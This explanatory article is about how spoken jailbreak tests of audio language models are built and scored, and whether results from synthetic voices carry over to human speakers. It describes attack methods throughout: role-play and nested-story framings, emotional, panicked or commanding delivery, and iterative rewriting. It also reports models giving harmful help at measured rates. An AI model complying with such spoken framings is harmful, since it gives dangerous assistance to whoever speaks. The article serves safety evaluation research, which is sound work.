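# Synthetic and human-recorded speech in tests of spoken jailbreaks

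## How spoken jailbreak tests are made and scored

A spoken jailbreak test measures how often an AI model that accepts speech gives harmful help when a voice asks for it. Companies train their chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on building a weapon or running a charity scam. A jailbreak is a request worded, delivered or altered so that the model answers anyway. Researchers first studied jailbreaks in typed text. When assistants such as ChatGPT began to hold conversations aloud, researchers began to test whether speech could get around safety training that had mostly used text. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) describes existing work on speech safety as overwhelmingly limited to English and to synthetic voices.

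### Audio models

An audio model is a language model that takes speech as input. In a cascaded design, a speech recogniser first turns the speech into text, and an ordinary language model answers the text. In ChatGPT's older voice feature, for example, one model transcribed the user, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply out (OpenAI, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). The language model in the middle received only words, so it had no access to tone of voice, background noise or the number of people talking. An end-to-end model processes the sound directly. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of spoken jailbreak tests, describes two ways of doing this. Some models use a speech encoder, a network that turns sound into lists of numbers, and feed those numbers to the language model alongside any text. Others cut the recording into short pieces and replace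 each piece with a symbol, which the language model handles much as it handles written words. In GLM-4-Voice, one such model, a piece lasts 0.08 seconds.

A system's design limits what a test can find. In a cascaded system, a speaker's voice can change the answer only by changing the transcript, so human and synthetic speech that produce the same transcript give the language model the same input. An end-to-end model may react to the voice itself. Recent products also mix these designs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's current voice models listen and respond continuously, without waiting for the user's turn to end, and OpenAI tells developers that GPT-Live-1 can hand reasoning over to a separate text model such as GPT-6 Astra. An outside tester may have no way of knowing which part of such a product refused a request.

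### From a written request to a score

The tests nearly always begin with text, which researchers take from published lists of harmful requests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 entries, but many overlap. Peng and colleagues therefore started from a version cut down to 50, added requests from three other lists, and removed duplicates by hand, which left 246. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench list that average about 14 words each.

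Text-to-speech (TTS) software then reads the requests out. Feng and colleagues instructed theirs to speak English in the voice of a middle-aged man, with a neutral accent and tone and at normal speed. The average recording lasted about six seconds. Peng and colleagues used Google's TTS service on its default settings, which produced a gender-neutral voice with an American accent. Synthetic speech is cheap and keeps the delivery constant, but it is somewhat less realistic.

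Next, the researchers send the audio files to the model, normally without playing them aloud into a microphone. Feng and colleagues sent the audio without accompanying text to ten models whose weights anyone can download.

A judge, usually another language model, then labels each answer. People could label a hundred answers themselves, but Peng and colleagues built a collection of 245,355 recordings. Their judge, a version of GPT-4o, scored each answer from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe), and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. When they compared 180 of its verdicts with human ones, the judge had wrongly reported a success in 1.7% of cases. That error rate is low, but the results also depend on the cut-off. An answer scored 3 was treated the same as a flat refusal, and a stricter team could reasonably have counted it as a successful attack.

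The last step is a division. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and Feng and colleagues write it as follows (with the symbols slightly simplified):

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\big(\tilde{x}_i,\, M(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of harmful requests, x̃ᵢ is the *i*th request as modified by the attacker, and M(x̃ᵢ) is the model's answer. E is the judge, which returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for any other. Suppose a tester sends ten harmful requests and gets harmful help with three of them, six refusals, and one muddled reply about something else. The sum is 3, so the attack success rate is 3/10, or 30%. The muddled reply scores 0, like the refusals, although the model may have misheard the request. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) handles this problem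 by checking comprehension before safety.

The formula does not account for the number of attempts per request. Some attacks try many versions of the same request and succeed if any one of them works. Feng and colleagues allowed 20 versions per request in their strongest attack, and Peng and colleagues allowed 600 in one of theirs. The denominator *n* is still the number of requests, so extra attempts can raise the rate but never lower it. If a model gives a harmful answer on one try in twenty, then twenty independent tries will produce at least one success about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same model can therefore score 5% with one try per request and 64% with twenty, so readers need to know the number of tries before comparing two scores.

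A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Feng and colleagues also put 100 harmless requests to their models and counted the refusals. With no defence, the ten models refused 17.1% of these requests. Adding a protective instruction to each model cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 46.1%.

Speech research has its own standard score, the word error rate, which measures how well a machine turned speech into text. It compares the machine's transcript with what the speaker really said:

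$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker asks "how do I open the lock on my front door", which is ten words, and the transcript reads "how do I open the clock on my door please". The transcript has one wrong word ("clock"), one missing word ("front") and one added word ("please"), so the word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The formula gives every error the same weight, although losing "front" hardly matters and "clock" changes what the person was asking about. The rate can exceed 100% if the machine adds enough words.

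Safety researchers use ASR to mean attack success rate, but speech engineers have long used it to mean automatic speech recognition. A sentence such as "background noise reduced ASR" might therefore mean that fewer attacks worked or that the transcripts got worse. In a test of a cascaded system, both can be true, since bad transcripts can make attacks fail. It helps to check which meaning a paper uses before reading its tables.

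### Plain requests and jailbreaks

A second confusion, between plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, affects the results more. A plain harmful request is spoken without any attempt to disguise it. A jailbreak adds something to the request, such as a fictional frame, an unusual delivery, or an edit to the audio. Studies commonly report results for both as attack success rates, even though a plain request involves no attack in the ordinary sense.

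Models give harmful answers far more often under attack than in response to plain requests. Feng and colleagues tested ten models, which gave harmful answers to 7.1% of plain spoken requests. Placing the request inside a role-play raised the figure to 37.6%, and searching through 20 combinations of language, accent, emotion and other vocal qualities raised it to 45.8%. Peng and colleagues, with 12 models, report 21.5% for plain requests and 96.2% for their strongest attack, which keeps rewriting the request based on the model's replies. The 96.2% is therefore not the chance that a voice assistant will help a person who simply asks for something harmful.

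The two teams' figures for plain spoken requests also differ by a factor of three, and the choice of models probably explains much of that. The 21.5% is an average over models with very different results. GPT-4o-Audio gave harmful answers to 3.3% of the requests and LLaMA-Omni to 58.9%. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to only 9.6% of the same requests in text, so most of its failures came with the switch to speech. Qwen2-Audio scored about 7% either way. Averaged over all 12 models, the difference is modest, 17.0% for text against 21.5% for speech.

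### The 2024 test of ChatGPT's voice mode

In May 2024, Shen, Wu and colleagues published *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, which they called the first systematic measurement of jailbreaks against that model's voice mode. At the time, OpenAI offered voice only through the ChatGPT app, so the team ran the tests by hand. They chose 30 questions, five on each of six subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, including fraud and hate speech. They converted the questions to speech with OpenAI's TTS software and played the recordings from a laptop to a phone about 10 centimetres away in a noise-free room. Two members of the team labelled the answers. The work took ten days and about 1,000 voice conversations.

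They used a synthetic voice "to avoid bias that human voices might introduce". To check whether the choice of synthetic voice mattered, they asked the plain questions in three of OpenAI's voices, one neutral, one female and one male. All three had an attack success rate of 0.233, or seven questions out of 30, and their scores matched in each of the six subjects. The team concluded that the voice made no difference and used the neutral one from then on.

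Five written jailbreaks that had worked well on typed versions of ChatGPT scored only 0.033 when spoken, compared with about 0.23 for the plain questions. One reason was that the spoken versions lasted 171 seconds on average, and the app could treat a pause between sentences as the end of the user's turn and reply before the forbidden question was spoken. Most of the other attempts drew a short refusal, even when the team replaced the forbidden question with a sum like 1 + 1, which suggests that a filter recognised the wording of the jailbreak. The team then wrote short fictional framings to be spoken aloud, which took about eight seconds to say and scored 0.778. This study of one app therefore produced rates from 3% to 78%, depending on what the voice said around the question.

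Shen and colleagues probably did not test an end-to-end model, although they describe their target as one. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it released only text and image input, with text output, and said that a new voice mode would follow. Two days later Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, pointed out that the app still used a cascaded system, which sent speech through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and passed the text to the language model. In late June, 9to5Google (2024) reported that OpenAI had delayed even the small first trial of the new mode by a month. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out advanced Voice Mode* (2024) dates its arrival among a small group of subscribers to 30 July, when the study was already public. Nobody seems to have confirmed which system the study tested, but the dates suggest it was the cascaded one.

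If so, the matching scores for the three voices are unsurprising, because Whisper would have transcribed three clear voices at close range with few errors, and the language model would have received much the same text each time. The result would then be very weak evidence about models that process the sound itself. The sample is also small. Seven successes in 30 questions are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 41%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between voices.

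Later teams sent audio files directly to the model instead of using a laptop and a phone, and replaced human labellers with a language model, but most kept the synthetic voice. Feng and colleagues call their scores evidence of vulnerability in a controlled setting and warn against reading them as a direct estimate of real-world success, since TTS may not capture spontaneous speech, natural accents, microphones or noise. A figure such as 7.1% describes how ten models responded to one list read aloud by one piece of software. People who use voice assistants hesitate, restart sentences, speak with all kinds of accents and often have a television on in the background, so it is unclear how much such a score shows about them.

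## When results from a synthetic voice carry over to human speakers

Anyone who applies a score for synthetic speech to human speakers relies on three premises:

1. The synthetic voice says the same words as a person would.
2. The model reacts to those words, or to features of the sound that synthetic and human voices share.
3. Nothing that the synthetic voice leaves out of human speech would have changed the answer.

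If all the premises hold, a person who asks aloud gets the same answer as the synthetic voice. The premise about words is fairly safe, at least for people who read from a script. The others depend on the model, and much of the evidence on them comes from tests that did not involve harmful requests.

### Why researchers use synthetic speech

The most obvious reason to test with synthetic speech is cost. In *VoiceBench*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested voice assistants on general knowledge, following instructions and safety. They used text-to-speech (TTS) because recording enough real speech would have been too expensive. Jailbreak tests need even more audio. One attack in the collection of Peng and colleagues rewords each of 246 harmful requests in 40 persuasive ways, so a human reader would have to record 9,840 texts. Testing whether the voice mattered would require a second reader.

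TTS software also lets a tester change the accent, the mood or the pronunciation of a consonant while holding the rest nearly constant. No one can say a sentence exactly the same way twice, so when a model answers two human recordings differently, a tester cannot easily tell which difference in the speech caused it. Other teams can then rerun the test on the same synthetic files. Peng and colleagues published their synthetic recordings but promised to keep their human ones private.

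Using TTS also means that nobody has to read harmful requests into a microphone. Recording just six human voices took Peng and colleagues a fair amount of work. They recruited six PhD students, who each read out all 246 requests, and they obtained the students' consent and submitted the plan to an ethics board beforehand.

### Whether the words are the same

A person reading from the same script as the software says the same words, apart from occasional slips. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o spell out symbols and numbers as words before the software read their texts, then checked the recordings by hand. To measure how much their software garbled words, Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, re-voiced 100 harmless dialogues turn by turn with TTS and transcribed the results with Whisper. The word error rate rose by at most 0.09%. (LALM is short for large audio-language model, another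 name for an audio model.)

The premise fails for some jailbreaks. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Google's software to turn 1,495 written jailbreaks into speech. Automatic tools had generated some of the texts, which contain scrambled words that look like typos, and the software spelled these words out. A person reading the same text aloud would probably stumble, guess or skip ahead.

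It also covers only read speech. The 246 requests average about 12 words and are phrased as written instructions. Someone who really wanted that kind of help might ask for it indirectly, over several sentences that no benchmark script contains. A synthetic voice reading the list can therefore stand in for a person reading it. Recording human readers would not show whether a synthetic voice can also stand in for a person talking spontaneously.

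Small differences in wording matter more than you would expect from the word error rate. Ivry and Watanabe had language models rate whole dialogues from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They measured how much lower harmful dialogues scored than safe ones, at the level of harm where the gap was smallest. A text-only model that read the true scripts scored those harmful dialogues 0.457 lower. When it read Whisper's transcripts instead, the gap shrank to 0.282, although Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong. They attribute this to the harm being carried by only a few words in a dialogue, so one error in the wrong place can remove the evidence. The same could happen if a speaker slurs the one word that makes a request dangerous.

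### What the model reacts to

In a cascaded system the language model receives only a transcript, so it almost necessarily reacts to the words rather than the voice. End-to-end models are harder to judge. One of them, LLaMA-Omni, gave harmful answers much more often to synthetic speech than to text. When Peng and colleagues played it the recordings of the six students, it gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the requests on average, close to the 58.9% for the synthetic voice. The typed requests used the same words, so the increase over text must come from something else, which synthetic and human speech seem to share.

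The team also plotted the activity of LLaMA-Omni's last layer for harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks. The three types formed separate groups when typed but a single cluster when spoken. Safety training on text apparently did not carry over to spoken requests. In this case, a weakness that researchers could find with TTS was also present with human speakers.

Other models may treat the two kinds of voice differently. Labrak, Sanchez-Cortes and colleagues (2026), in *How to Leverage Synthetic Speech for LLM-Based ASR Systems?*, looked inside a model for the place where the difference sits. (ASR in their title means speech recognition.) Their system feeds speech through an encoder into Llama 3.2 3B, a text model with 28 layers, which writes out a transcript. They took recorded phone calls between bank customers and agents, and had TTS software produce a synthetic version of the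 same utterances. At each layer they reduced the model's internal state to two dimensions and estimated how densely the real and the synthetic utterances filled that space. The overlap between the two clouds is

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(p_{\text{real}}(z),\, p_{\text{synthetic}}(z)\big)\, dz$$

where *z* is a position in the space and each *p* is the density of one kind of speech there. The result is 0 if the clouds never meet and 1 if they coincide. It was 0.23 at layer 3, still 0.23 at layer 14, and 0.78 at layer 28. The first half of the model keeps real and synthetic speech apart, and by the last layer they have nearly merged.

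The similarity between synthetic and human speech at the last layer is good news for transcription, because that layer determines which words come out. Two recordings of the same sentence should produce the same transcript, so a transcription system should discard the voice by the end. The implications for safety are less clear. A chat model must also either answer or refuse, and the experiment doesn't show which layer determines that. Refusal may depend on the early or middle layers, where the two kinds of speech still look different.

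The comparison also mixes the difference between human and synthetic voices with a difference in recording, because the real speech came over a telephone and the synthetic speech came straight from a computer. On an automatic measure of how natural speech sounds, with a maximum of 5, the synthetic recordings scored 4.36 and the real calls 2.08. When Labrak and colleagues added white noise to the synthetic files, the overlap at layer 14 rose from 0.23 to 0.68. White noise does not make a voice more human, so much of the separation was probably due to the synthetic recordings being clean. Tests with clean TTS audio would differ from real use in the same way. The study covers one model and one TTS system, and it tested no harmful requests.

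Ivry and Watanabe tested something closer to safety by re-voicing dialogues while keeping the words, speaker and emotion the same. The judge models rated the re-voiced versions safer in every set-up, though only by 0.014 to 0.031 points. The original dialogues were also synthetic, so the experiment compares one synthetic voice with another. The difference between a human voice and a synthetic one could be larger.

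Another test reversed the audio in 160-millisecond pieces, which destroys the words but keeps the length of the speech and its rise and fall in energy. For some models, tone of voice still had part of its effect on the ratings. For Audio Flamingo 3, tone had almost no effect on how well it detected harm, with or without the words. So some models respond to how something is said, but how much they respond varies by model.

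### Borrowing a human delivery

Voice cloning, in which software imitates a sample of a real person's speech, sits between an off-the-shelf synthetic voice and a human recording. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, used it to bring human emotion into a controlled test. Using CREMA-D, a public set of emotional recordings, a cloning system spoke every request in AdvBench in a neutral tone and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness), each at three strengths, with the speaker held fixed. The team remade a recording unless at least three trained listeners agreed unanimously on its emotion and strength. They played the resulting 8,320 recordings to ten models, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and contained harmful information.

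The emotion in a voice can change how often a model gives unsafe answers, even when the words stay the same. MiniCPM-o 2.6, an end-to-end model, gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of requests in a neutral voice and 8.0% in an angry one. With strong anger, the rate was 16.9%, about five times the neutral rate. SALMONN 7B's rate was highest with a neutral voice, at 34.2%, and fell to 21.7% with a fearful one. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4% with every emotion. Testing with only a neutral voice would have underestimated the risk for MiniCPM-o 2.6 and overestimated it for SALMONN 7B.

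Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium-strength emotion is often the most dangerous. That holds for five of the ten models, each tested on its own worst emotion, and some of the differences amount to only a few requests. The finding that delivery matters for some models is better supported, and it counts against the premise that what a flat synthetic voice leaves out has no effect on a model's answer.

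The human speaker still contributes little, because the cloned voice copies a mood from a sample but software sets the pauses and the stress on each word. Requiring listeners to agree unanimously also leaves only clear examples of each emotion, whereas real callers often sound a bit annoyed and a bit tired at once.

### Agreement among synthetic voices

Researchers often respond to concerns about synthetic voices by adding more of them. Song and colleagues used 118 voices from Google's TTS service, in British, Australian, American and Indian accents. Chen and colleagues compared five voices from three TTS systems and found that six voice assistants ranked similarly with each. With all five voices, the cascaded assistant came first, VITA fifth and Mini-Omni last. The order of the other three varied, with LLaMA-Omni ranking second with Google's voices but fourth with MeloTTS. The team therefore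 treats Google's voice as a reliable stand-in.

The comparison used general questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, so it does not directly measure refusals. The safety part of VoiceBench consists of 520 harmful requests, all in a synthetic voice. Two of the knowledge sets use real speech, one with 200 questions that volunteers recorded on their own devices and one with 553 questions in a range of accents.

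The other gap is that all five voices came from software. Suppose a tester averages a model's score over *n* synthetic voices. The average has three parts:

$$\bar{y} = \mu + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i$$

Here μ is the score the model would get with human speakers, *b* is the error that all synthetic voices share, and εᵢ is the error specific to voice *i*. Averaging over more voices shrinks the εᵢ part but leaves *b* unchanged. If scores for single voices vary by about 5 points, the average over 118 independent voices varies by about half a point (5/√118). The spread between synthetic voices does not depend on *b*, so close agreement among them is not evidence that *b* is small.

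One of VoiceBench's results shows a shared error of this kind. Chen and colleagues made synthetic versions of the 200 questions that volunteers had recorded, and all six assistants they compared did better on the synthetic versions. Five of them gained at most 0.21 points on the five-point scale, but VITA went from 2.15 to 3.21. Synthetic voices alone would have made VITA look like a middling assistant, while with real recordings it was nearly the worst of the six. The team suspects noise in the recordings, because the volunteers did not have studio equipment. That may well be right, but users would not have studio equipment either.

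Using varied synthetic voices does not remove the problem. Labrak and colleagues gave each speaker in each call a different synthetic voice, and by a standard measure of how far apart voices are, their synthetic speakers varied more than the real ones. The model's early layers still separated the two sets. This is a reason to be careful with the figure of 118 voices. Testing that many shows that a result does not depend on one odd voice, but all 118 may be clean and evenly paced in the same way.

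### Six human speakers reading harmful requests

The recordings by the six PhD students test the whole inference at once, at least for plain harmful requests. Peng and colleagues chose one man and one woman from each of three groups, Chinese, Indian and white American, and report the average over all six. The table gives attack success rates for five of the 12 models and the average for all 12. All the synthetic voices in the table have an American accent.

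| Model | Typed | Synthetic, neutral | Synthetic, male | Synthetic, female | Six human speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| SALMONN | 38.2% | 38.6% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 33.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 12.6% | 14.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9% | 7.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Average of 12 models | 17.0% | 22.1% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 21.5% |

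Human speech averages 0.6 points below the neutral synthetic voice, but this gap may be an artefact. The paper gives two figures for GLM-4-Voice with the same synthetic voice, 26.4% in this comparison and 19.5% elsewhere. With the lower figure, the synthetic voice averages 21.5% and the gap disappears.

Ten of the 12 models changed by no more than 1.5 points, and SALMONN changed the most, falling by about 5. The models rank in the same order, from most to least harmful, with the human voice and the neutral synthetic voice. Using the other figure for GLM-4-Voice only makes it swap places with SpeechGPT. Claims that one model refuses more reliably than another therefore seem to carry over quite well, at least for requests read from a script.

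The choice of synthetic voice can also change the result. In the table, Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled when the team switched from the neutral voice to a male or female one from the same company, while the human average was almost exactly the neutral figure. Had the team used only the male voice, it would have reported about twice the human rate, and it could not have known from the synthetic results alone which voice best matched human speakers.

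This is the best evidence in favour of TTS among the studies discussed so far, but it has limits that matter for safety. An average over six speakers can hide one who gets harmful answers more often. If five speakers got them for 20% of their requests and the sixth for 29%, the average would be only 21.5%. The students also spoke only the plain requests, while the jailbreaks all used synthetic voices, so the comparison does not show whether a jailbreak works equally well when a person speaks it. Other teams have since compared human and synthetic recordings more directly.

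### What text-to-speech leaves out

A synthetic voice reading a list lacks hesitations, interruptions, overlapping talk, background noise, most accents and the distortion of a cheap microphone or a phone line. Ivry and Watanabe, whose dialogues are entirely synthetic, warn that automated judges may fail under accents, dialects or background noise, and they name natural, multilingual speech as the next step.

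Chen and colleagues added typical slips of speech to synthetic speech. They used GPT-4o to rewrite ordinary questions with these slips and Google's software to read the results aloud. In a question about the placebo phenomenon, for example, the speaker says "nocebo" first and then corrects it. On average, such corrections lowered the quality of the assistants' answers by 12.6%. Filled pauses like "uh" lowered it by about 10%, mispronounced words by about 20%, and grammatical errors by less than 3%.

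The averages combine very different results for different designs. The cascaded assistant lost less than 3% from any kind of hesitation or self-correction, though it lost 14% from mispronunciations. VITA, an end-to-end model, lost about a quarter of its score from "uh" alone. The premise that omissions do not matter is therefore reasonable for some systems and wrong for others. Even this test probably understates the effect, because software that reads "uh" from a script does not hesitate as a person does, and the recordings contain no overlapping speech.

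The team also varied the speed, pitch, volume and apparent age of the voice. The assistants' performance held steady within a range and got worse past some threshold. The end-to-end models did worse when speech was slower than half or faster than one and a half times normal speed, and VITA also did worse with children's voices and high voices. A default TTS voice at normal speed and volume falls in the middle of all these ranges, so tests that use only that voice can miss these drops in performance.

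All of these results concern ordinary questions. A drop in the quality of ordinary answers shows that a model is having trouble with the speech, but not whether attacks will succeed more or less often. The attack success rate falls if the model mishears a harmful request, but rises if it understands the request and misses the cue that would have made it refuse.

### Breaking a model and showing that it is robust

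The premises matter much less when the claim is only that an attack works. If a synthetic voice gets a model to explain how to run a charity scam, the tester has shown that the model can be jailbroken, even if a human voice would have failed. Attackers can use TTS too, since the software is cheap and they do not mind sounding like a machine. But the attacker must be able to deliver the audio as the tester did, and somebody should read the model's answer, because automatic judges sometimes flag harmless ones.

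A claim that a model is robust is far more demanding. It covers everyone who might speak to the model, including people who sound nothing like the test recordings. A thought experiment shows how little synthetic tests can contribute on their own. Imagine two models. Model A refuses harmful requests whoever speaks them. Model B refuses them only in a clean, evenly paced voice, because its developers made all the spoken examples for its safety training with TTS software. A tester plays 500 harmful requests to both, in as many synthetic voices as the budget allows, and both refuse every time. The result was certain under either description:

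$$\frac{P(500 \text{ refusals} \mid A)}{P(500 \text{ refusals} \mid B)} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 means that the test gives no reason to believe in A over B. Another 5,000 synthetic requests would leave it at 1, but an afternoon of testing with one tired person on a bad phone line could distinguish the two models.

Model B is an extreme case but a plausible one. Developers do train on synthetic speech, and Chen and colleagues chose Google's TTS partly because none of the models they tested had been trained on it. Labrak and colleagues found that at least one model contains the information needed to separate real from synthetic speech. Whether any commercial model behaves like B has to be tested, and matched recordings, in which a human and a synthetic voice say the same words, are valuable because they can show that a model is unlike B for the speakers and requests in the test. Its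 refusals of synthetic voices are then some evidence that it would refuse human speakers too.

For some models, the rate of harmful answers to a clean synthetic voice is an upper limit on the rate for human speakers, but a tester cannot know in advance which models these are. A clean voice might be expected to give the highest rate because a model understands it best, and so is least likely to be safe merely by mishearing. SALMONN's results in the table fit this idea, because it gave fewer harmful answers to the human speakers. MiniCPM-o 2.6 does not fit it, since strong anger multiplied its rate by five. Neither does VITA-1.5, whose rate was slightly higher with human speakers than with any of the three synthetic voices in the table.

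Tests with human recordings also need to cover a range of voices, and six speakers cover little of it. Suppose that one person in ten has a voice or manner of speaking that gets past a model's refusals. A random sample of six speakers would have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including nobody from that group, and it would take 29 speakers to bring that chance below 5%. If a team publishes only the average over its speakers, readers can't tell whether the sample included such a person.

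## What human recordings have shown

Two teams have tested whether jailbreaks still work when a person speaks them, each with 20 requests. A third team collected plain requests in five languages from 52 volunteers, far more speakers than the other tests had. The two small tests suggest that jailbreaks also work in a human voice, at rates that appear similar to those for synthetic speech, but they could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

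### Twenty jailbreak stories read aloud

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested whether the manner of speaking affects how well a jailbreak works. They started from DeepInception, a written jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside a story with several layers of characters. They used OpenAI's text-to-speech software to read the stories aloud in a neutral voice and in five styles taken from research on persuasion. One of the styles, authoritative demand, has a low pitch, steady pace and firm tone.

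To check whether the results depended on the synthetic voice, the team randomly chose 20 of the 520 requests in AdvBench and had people record the stories, once in a plain voice and once in the authoritative style. They also repeated the test on 50 requests with Google's TTS software. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Voice | Requests | Typed | Plain voice | Authoritative voice |
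|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's TTS | 520 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | Google's TTS | 50 | 46.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | Human speakers | 20 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenAI's TTS | 520 | 86.2% | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google's TTS | 50 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Human speakers | 20 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 9 of the 20 stories read in a plain human voice, and Gemini to 12, so a person can jailbreak these models by reading a story aloud.

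Yu and colleagues also conclude that the order of the conditions stays the same with human voices. The table supports this only for the authoritative style, which scores highest in every row. For GPT-4o, the neutral voice scores higher than typed text with OpenAI's software but lower in the two smaller tests. For Gemini, the order of those two depends on which figure is used for the neutral synthetic voice, which the paper reports as 84.0% in one place and 88.0% in another. In the human recordings, the authoritative style leads by only two stories out of 20 for each model. If the style had no effect and two answers happened to change, both would change in its favour a quarter of the time.

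The team describes the human rates as slightly lower than those of the large synthetic test, and blames the small sample. A small sample makes a rate noisier, but it does not push the rate down. If *p* is the true rate and the *n* requests are a random draw, the observed rate is right on average and misses by a typical amount called the standard error:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

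With *p* at 48%, the standard error is about 11 points for 20 requests and 2 points for 520. The error can go in either direction. For GPT-4o, the human recordings scored 3 points below the synthetic voice in the plain style and 1 point above it in the authoritative style.

Gemini's rates dropped by 24 and 18 points, but its typed rate also dropped, from 86.2% to 60%. Typed requests involve no voice, so the human speakers cannot be the reason for most of the fall. The 20 requests are unlikely to have been harder for Gemini just by chance, because with a true rate of 86%, a random draw of 20 would give 12 or fewer successes only about 0.4% of the time. The 50 requests in the other small test also scored lower when typed, so something else may have changed between the runs, such as the version of Gemini that Google was serving.

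The team had made synthetic versions of all 520 stories but did not report how the synthetic voice did on the 20 that people recorded, which would have been a better comparison. The only other result for those 20 stories is for the typed versions, and the plain human voice came within one story of it for both models.

The speakers also followed the story and style templates that the team had written for the TTS software. This keeps the words and the intended tone the same, but somebody who told the story in their own way might do better or worse. The description of the test also omits the number of speakers, so it's unclear whether the 20 recordings in each style reflect many voices or one.

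### Three speakers, sixty recordings

Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of each request fixed and changed only the delivery. (Prosody is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech.) They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar list, HarmBench, and had Microsoft's text-to-speech software read each one in six ways: neutral, panicked, angry, commanding, fast and whispered. They removed five requests with faulty or duplicate audio, leaving 95. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges rated it harmful and it had more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of substance.

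Qwen2-Audio's answers depended heavily on how the requests were spoken. It gave harmful answers to 4 of the 95 requests in the neutral voice (4.2%), 38 in the panicked voice (40.0%) and 29 in the commanding voice (30.5%). The wording stayed the same, with no story around the request. A team that tested only the neutral voice would have called this model fairly safe.

To check their results from synthetic speech, Qian and Li had three English speakers each record the same 20 requests, giving 60 recordings per style. With coached panic, 25 of the 60 recordings (41.7%) got a harmful answer, and in a commanding tone 19 did (31.7%). Both figures are within two percentage points of those for synthetic speech. Qian and Li do not name the model alongside these results, but it was probably Qwen2-Audio, because GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 15 of the 95 synthetic requests even when a success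 in any of the six deliveries counted.

The human recordings also help with a weakness of the synthetic test. The software's female voice could not go low enough to sound commanding, so Qian and Li used a male voice for that style, which changed the speaker along with the tone. In the human recordings, three people each took on a commanding tone themselves, and their rate was about the same as the synthetic one. The change of voice therefore probably did not drive the synthetic result.

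The check did not include neutral human recordings, so it can't show how much the coaching added. If the three speakers had got harmful answers for 30% of requests in their ordinary voices, panic would have mattered little. The results of Peng and colleagues suggest otherwise, because their six students got harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio for only 7.2% of requests read normally. But that study used a different list of requests and a different judge, so it is a poor substitute for 60 neutral recordings by the same three speakers.

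The close match between 41.7% and 40.0% looks impressive, so it is worth working out how precise the human figure is. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit an observed share reasonably well. For an observed share p̂ out of *n* trials it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 25 out of 60, the range is about 30% to 54%.

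That calculation treats the 60 recordings as 60 separate pieces of evidence, and Qian and Li themselves warn that they are not. The three speakers read the same 20 requests. If a request gets past the model in one voice, it is more likely to do so in the others, so the second and third recordings add less than the first. A standard correction reduces the sample to an effective size:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

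Here *m* is the number of recordings per request (3), and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same request, from 0 (none) to 1 (always the same answer). If *r* is 0, the 60 recordings count as 60 independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, they count as 30, and the interval widens to about 26% to 59%. If *r* is 1, the second and third speakers add no information, so the recordings count as 20 and the interval runs from about 23% to 63%.

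The recordings are also grouped by speaker, with 20 from each. If the speaker matters only slightly, with *r* within a speaker at 0.1 and *m* at 20, the effective size is 60/2.9, or about 21. The real uncertainty could be wider still, because the formula handles one kind of grouping at a time and these data have both. The synthetic rate of 40% is therefore consistent with the human recordings, but so would be a rate of 25% or 60%.

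A tester would learn much more from 60 recordings if 60 people each read a different request. But 60 people are harder to recruit than three, and each must agree to be recorded saying something harmful.

### RedVox

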